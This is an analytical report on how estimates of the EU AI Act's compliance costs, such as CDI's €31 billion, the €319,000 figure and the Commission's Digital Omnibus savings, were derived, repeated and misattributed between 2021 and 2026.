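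The Commission also said that CDI had ignored the benefits of legal certainty and public trust. Mueller replied that there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding back European AI start-ups. Neither side estimated how large those benefits would be. CDI was estimating only costs, so the omission does not make its €31 billion figure wrong, but that figure alone could not show whether the law was worth passing.

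Meeri Haataja and Joanna Bryson criticised both sides in August 2021. Haataja heads Saidot, a Finnish company that sells AI governance software, and Bryson is a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin. They looked at costs to individual organisations, left the economy-wide totals for later, and asked the Commission to explain parts of its analysis further. They called CDI a "high-profile US lobbyist" and faulted it for overlooking the difference between the impact assessment and the support study.

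CEPS made the same complaint, pointing out that the page numbers CDI cited for the impact assessment match only the study. Mueller presented the 17% and the €400,000 as the Commission's own results, so readers of CDI's report would not have learned that the Commission and its contractors disagreed.

### CDI's second report: what counts as AI

In December 2021, CDI shifted its argument from the share of AI that was high-risk to the meaning of "AI". The proposal defined an AI system as software that uses any of a list of techniques to produce outputs for goals that people set. The list included logic- and knowledge-based methods and statistical approaches as well as machine learning. Barczentewicz and Mueller argued that this covered most software. Their simplest example is a school that uses an Excel macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. The macro would be a high-risk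 AI system because it applies logical rules and helps decide who gets a place.

A spreadsheet macro is a good but extreme example of the problem with scaling compliance costs to a system's value. The macro may cost a few hundred euros to make, but reading the rules and documenting it could cost many times more.

Other examples are weaker. One is a tool that helps a bank's call-centre staff find a customer's files. The authors count it as high-risk because it relates to financial services, but the Act's list covers systems that assess creditworthiness, which this tool does not do.

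A broad definition does not justify the €31 billion either, because that figure comes from forecasts of AI spending, which do not include Excel macros. If the law covered ordinary software, a new estimate of its total cost would have to account for how many such tools were in high-risk uses and how much work each required. Barczentewicz and Mueller did not attempt one. They repeated the earlier "upwards of €30B" and the €400,000, and proposed narrowing the definition, either to machine learning that people cannot interpret or to systems with particular capabilities.

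Barczentewicz and Mueller also returned to quality management, with a better argument than Mueller's in July. The Commission's reasoning concerned existing companies, but much of the promise of a new technology lies in companies not yet founded, which have no quality system. Some would build one anyway to win customers, so not all of the cost is due to the law. Still, the criticism applies to the Commission's estimate, though not to the support study, which they accused of looking "only at costs to existing businesses". In that study, Renda and colleagues had priced a quality system from scratch and warned that the cost could keep new firms out. The CDI report quotes that warning.

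### One small firm, three estimates

A hypothetical company with 50 employees and a turnover of €10 million sells one high-risk system, a €170,000 program for ranking job applicants. The company has no quality management system, and under the proposal it may assess its own product.

| Cost to the provider | Commission | Support study | CDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the five requirements | €6,000–7,000 | €18,629–29,277 | €28,900 |
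| Quality system and product documentation, first year | Not counted | €156,000–231,000 | Up to €401,450 |
| Upkeep in each later year | Not counted | €62,400 | €71,400 |

In the top row, the study's lower figure assumes the average saving from business as usual in 2025. CDI's €28,900 is 17% of €170,000, a cost that CDI did not include in its €400,000 figure. For the quality system, the study's column uses its formula for smaller firms and excludes fees for outside audits and reviews. The top two rows overlap slightly because the product documentation includes some testing.

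For this firm, CDI's €400,000 is roughly double what the study's method gives, and the Commission's €6,000–7,000 leaves out most of the cost. At a 10% profit margin, the quality system and documentation would take 16% to 23% of the first year's profit, and upkeep would take about 6% of profit in later years. If the firm already had a quality system, the same formula would give a cost of €37,000 to €52,000 in the first year and no extra upkeep.

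## 2022 to 2026: the figures in the making and amending of the law

By 2022, CDI's figures had reached the European Parliament. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Axel Voss, a German member, urged the committees handling the proposal to order a substitute impact assessment from Parliament's own staff. Without naming CDI, he repeated its claims that the high-risk label could affect 35% of the economy and that compliance could cost a small firm 40% of its profit.

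Voss stated some of CDI's figures more strongly than CDI had. CDI wrote that a small firm could pay up to €400,000, while Voss wrote that a quality management system alone costs "at least" that much. CDI's example was a business with a turnover of €10 million. Voss called this the average turnover for European small and medium-sized firms, although the Commission had put such a firm's yearly value added at €174,000.

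His questions about the estimate were better than his numbers. He asked why it ignored outside legal advice, staff time diverted from other work, and firms that would give up on AI because of the cost. He also quoted a remark by Renda and colleagues that the high-risk share would depend partly on how companies responded to the law. A company that can escape the rules by dropping a feature may well do so, which would lower the high-risk share but make the product worse.

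### One provider, four results

In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues at the consultancy Intellera recalculated the cost in late 2022 for a model provider with 150 employees, 50 of them developers. The provider spent 15% of its revenue of about €23 million on research and development.

| Method | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Support study's cost per AI unit, applied to all revenue | €3,977,779 | 17.3% |
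| The same, applied only to research and development | €610,947 | 2.7% |
| Software fees, plus 4% of research and development, plus certification | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| The same, with help from publicly funded innovation hubs | €229,444 | 1.0% |

The first method counts all of the company's revenue, including revenue from customer support, as spending on AI development. Pellegrino and colleagues rejected it for that reason and preferred the third. But all four methods assume that everything the company develops is high-risk.

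The €301,200 consists of €146,400 in software fees, €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for certification. Almost half of the software fees, €71,400, is the support study's figure for the yearly upkeep of a quality management system. Pellegrino and colleagues treated it as a subscription, but in the study most of it is a salary. The €138,000 is the midpoint of a range of 2% to 6% of research spending, for which they gave no data. Across that range, the total would run from €232,000 to €370,000.

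The total leaves out set-up costs and the risk management system that Article 9 of the proposal required, which the support study had not priced either. The saving in the last row comes from letting the hubs do all the record-keeping and half the work of informing users, which moves the cost to the public budget.

### How much AI is high-risk?

The Commission's estimate of the total cost for the EU depended heavily on its assumption that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The German organisation appliedAI tested this assumption twice. In late 2022 it surveyed 113 AI start-ups in the EU, and a third of them expected their systems to count as high-risk. In 2023 it reviewed 106 AI systems used in companies and classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not determine the risk class of the other 40%.

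Neither sample represents the market, and start-ups worried about the law had more reason to answer a survey about it. The second exercise is still more informative because it started from actual systems and showed how unclear the categories were. Depending on how the unclear cases are classified, between 18% and 58% of the systems were high-risk. Under the Commission's method, which adds €30 million for each percentage point, that range would mean a cost of €540 million to €1.7 billion a year, compared with the published €100–500 million.

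### What the final Act changed

Both exercises used drafts of the Act. The version adopted in 2024 defines AI more narrowly and no longer lists statistical and logic-based techniques. Article 6(3) also exempts systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk. A system may qualify for this exemption if it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human decision. Systems that profile people never qualify, so software that ranks job applicants stays high-risk.

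Using the exemption also brings compliance costs. As the trade association DIGITALEUROPE complained in *Digital simplification package* (2025), a provider had to document why its system was exempt and still enter it in the EU's database.

Other changes added costs that the 2021 estimates could not have included:

- Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. DIGITALEUROPE described this as a duty of providers, which it is not, but rightly pointed out that it overlaps with the assessments the GDPR already requires. Deployers can reuse those, so the extra cost should be less than that of a whole new assessment.
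- Article 4 required providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to make sure that their staff understood AI well enough. It has applied since February 2025.

Article 63, by contrast, could lower costs for firms with fewer than ten employees by letting them meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. The duty still applies to these firms, and the saving will depend on how much work the simplified version removes.

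### Where DIGITALEUROPE's €3.3 billion comes from

By 2025, companies and governments were arguing about how much of the law to delay or cut. In *The Executive Brief* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE put the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, assuming the Act covered 10% of AI products. It credited the 2021 support study but did not show how it calculated the figure.

The study has no such yearly figure. Its highest projection for a single year, as reprinted by Pellegrino and colleagues, is €11.4 billion in 2025. That projection covers all AI and deducts nothing for business as usual. A tenth of it is €1.1 billion, or €726 million after the deduction. Adding the study's estimate for certification still gives less than €2 billion.

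However, the study's projections for the six years from 2020 to 2025 add up to €33.2 billion, and a tenth of that is €3.3 billion. The number probably comes from this calculation, since the match is close. If so, DIGITALEUROPE presented a six-year total as a yearly cost. CDI had reached €31 billion by adding up the same projections without 2020.

In March 2026, the €31 billion figure reappeared in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine by DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl. She also warned that compliance costs could cut AI investment by 20%, another claim CDI made in 2021. Her references list neither CDI nor CEPS's rebuttal. She repeated the figure of €3.3 billion a year, this time without the 10% assumption, and wrote that complying "costs" this much, although the high-risk duties did not yet apply. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE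 urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* repeated the yearly figure.

In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Heather (2025) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the Act imposed "substantial compliance costs" on American businesses, but he did not give CDI's number or any other estimate.

### €319,000, €600,000 and the European Round Table

Another figure from this campaign, an initial cost of €319,000, is often credited to the European Round Table for Industry (ERT), a group of large European companies. James Wondrasek's *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB* (2026), a guide on a software company's website, is one example. The source is ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, but ERT was one of nearly 50 signatories. DIGITALEUROPE's version of the statement (2026), dated 12 March, has the full list.

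The signatories wrote that a small or medium-sized firm could face up to €319,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year after that, and they attributed both numbers to the Commission's analysis. Their footnote cites the 2021 impact assessment for the €319,000, but the number comes from the support study. It is the top of the study's range for a firm with 50 employees and no quality management system, and it combines about €247,500 in one-off costs with €71,400 for a year's upkeep. Bonefeld-Dahl rounded the number to €320,000 and correctly cited the support study.

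The €319,000 therefore includes the first year's running costs. The €150,000 for each later year is more than twice the study's €71,400, and the footnote does not identify which Commission document that figure comes from.

They also applied the number to the wrong firms. Their statement was mainly about makers of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, who wanted the EU to regulate AI in their products through existing product-safety laws. Many of these firms already have a quality system. By the study's formula, a firm with 50 employees would pay €88,000 to €131,000 to upgrade its system, including outside audits, some of which it may need under the product-safety rules anyway.

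The signatories then raised the initial cost to €600,000, citing a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association. Bonefeld-Dahl broke this down into €300,000 a year in operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. At least half of the €600,000 recurs each year, so the total is at most a first-year cost. DIGITALEUROPE and the other signatories attributed the difference from €319,000 to "real-world costs not fully captured in the 2021 baseline", such as compliance staff and outside certification. The support study had included both staff and certification, at lower prices.

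Wondrasek's guide lists a second estimate of €193,000–330,000 beside the €319,000 and credits it to the "Centre for European Policy". Those are the support study's own totals for a firm of 100 people, and CEPS was the think tank behind that study. A reader would therefore think that two sources roughly agree, when both figures come from one.

### The Commission's savings estimate

Industry was trying to shape the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Niestadt explained in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, that member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, and that the technical standards for how firms should comply were also late.

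In the accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the European Commission conceded that there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs", since most of the Act did not yet apply. It instead used a figure of €10,000 from its 2021 impact assessment, which is the amount before the final deduction for business as usual that produced the €6,000–7,000 estimate. The Commission called the €10,000 the "theoretical maximum" for companies that follow standard business procedures. That sum leaves out robustness testing, human oversight and quality management, so it is a maximum only for a firm that needs to do nothing new in those areas. The Commission also kept the 5–15% high-risk share without making a new count.

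From these and other assumptions, the European Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297–433 million a year:

| Proposed change | Yearly saving | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Drop companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 firms at €1,000 each |
| Delay the high-risk duties until standards are ready | €68–204 million | 34% of €200–600 million |
| Supervise some systems centrally | €3.7 million | 62 fewer public employees |
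| Simplify documentation for firms just above SME size | €2.5 million | 1,250 firms at €2,000 each |
| Stop registering exempted systems | €148,500 | 1,485 firms at €100 each |

The duty to train staff, which was not in the 2021 proposal, accounts for between half and three quarters of the total. Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million a year from simpler technical documentation for smaller firms, but that figure is the sum of the first and fourth rows, and documentation accounts for only €2.5 million of it.

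Even the €2.5 million looks too high. The European Commission started from 38,000 firms of the relevant size and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems. These figures give about 520 firms, not 1,250, and a saving of roughly €1 million.

The estimate for the delay matters more. Its baseline is the 2021 total of €100–500 million plus €100 million for outside checks. The 34% comes from a survey that asked companies how much more they would pay without standards:

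- 20% expected an increase of more than 80%;
- 13% expected 50–80%;
- 27% expected 20–50%;
- the remaining 40% gave no figure.

The average is 34% only if respondents who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, it is about 57%, and the saving would be €113–340 million. The exact percentages are consistent with 15 or 30 responses, so a few different answers could change either average considerably. The saving also ends once the standards are ready.

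The Commission's figures again leave out the largest cost for a new provider, the quality management system. The Commission proposed extending simplified quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones, and calculated that about 7,000 more companies would benefit, but it did not estimate how much they would save. It assumed that up to 7,425 companies with ten or more employees provide high-risk AI. As a rough calculation, if a quarter of these had no quality system and each paid the €156,000–231,000 that the support study's method gives for a self-assessing firm of 50 employees, the first-year cost would be €290–430 million. The whole proposal was expected to save about the same amount in a year.

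The Commission updated one assumption, the hourly wage. It estimated the cost of registering exempted systems using a labour cost of €40 an hour, based on Eurostat's average of €37.19 for the information sector in 2020. At €40 instead of €32, the support study's estimate of €29,277 per system would be about €35,200.

*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) criticised the savings estimates as "overly simplistic and one-sided" because negative effects could outweigh the savings. This criticism is fair for the high-risk duties, because the European Commission acknowledged that a delay would postpone the benefits for fundamental rights but did not estimate the value of that loss and weigh it against the savings.

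### What companies have reported so far

The survey that produced the 34% figure is also the closest the Commission came to measuring costs. It ran for two weeks in September 2025 among signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to meet some of the Act's requirements early. The Commission received 44 responses, almost half from companies with more than 750 employees.

These companies had already done some of the work, so they were better informed than most. But they volunteered for both the pact and the survey, and they picked their answers from ranges. The results cannot give an average cost per high-risk system, and no survey at that date could have recorded the cost of duties that did not yet apply.

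Because staff training was already compulsory, the survey could record what companies spent on it. Just over half of respondents had already been training staff but paid extra because they were unsure what the law required. 36% put the yearly amount at up to €10,000, 17% at €10,000 to €50,000, and 8% at more than €100,000. The Commission's figure of €1,000 per company is near the bottom of the lowest range, and more than a quarter of the answers were above that range. The Commission argued that large firms were overrepresented and that many companies would train their staff anyway. Both points are reasonable, but neither supports €1,000 specifically, and doubling that guess would add more to the total saving than the delay was expected to contribute.

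Fees for outside checks are also uncertain because assessors may be scarce. DIGITALEUROPE, citing an association of notified bodies, reported that only about 20 of the 44 bodies that certify medical devices planned to seek approval to assess AI as well. Makers of AI-based devices could therefore face higher prices than the support study assumed, or longer waits, whose cost the study did not estimate.

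The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In 2021 the Commission estimated the costs for 2025, so the first providers will have to bear them almost three years later than it assumed.
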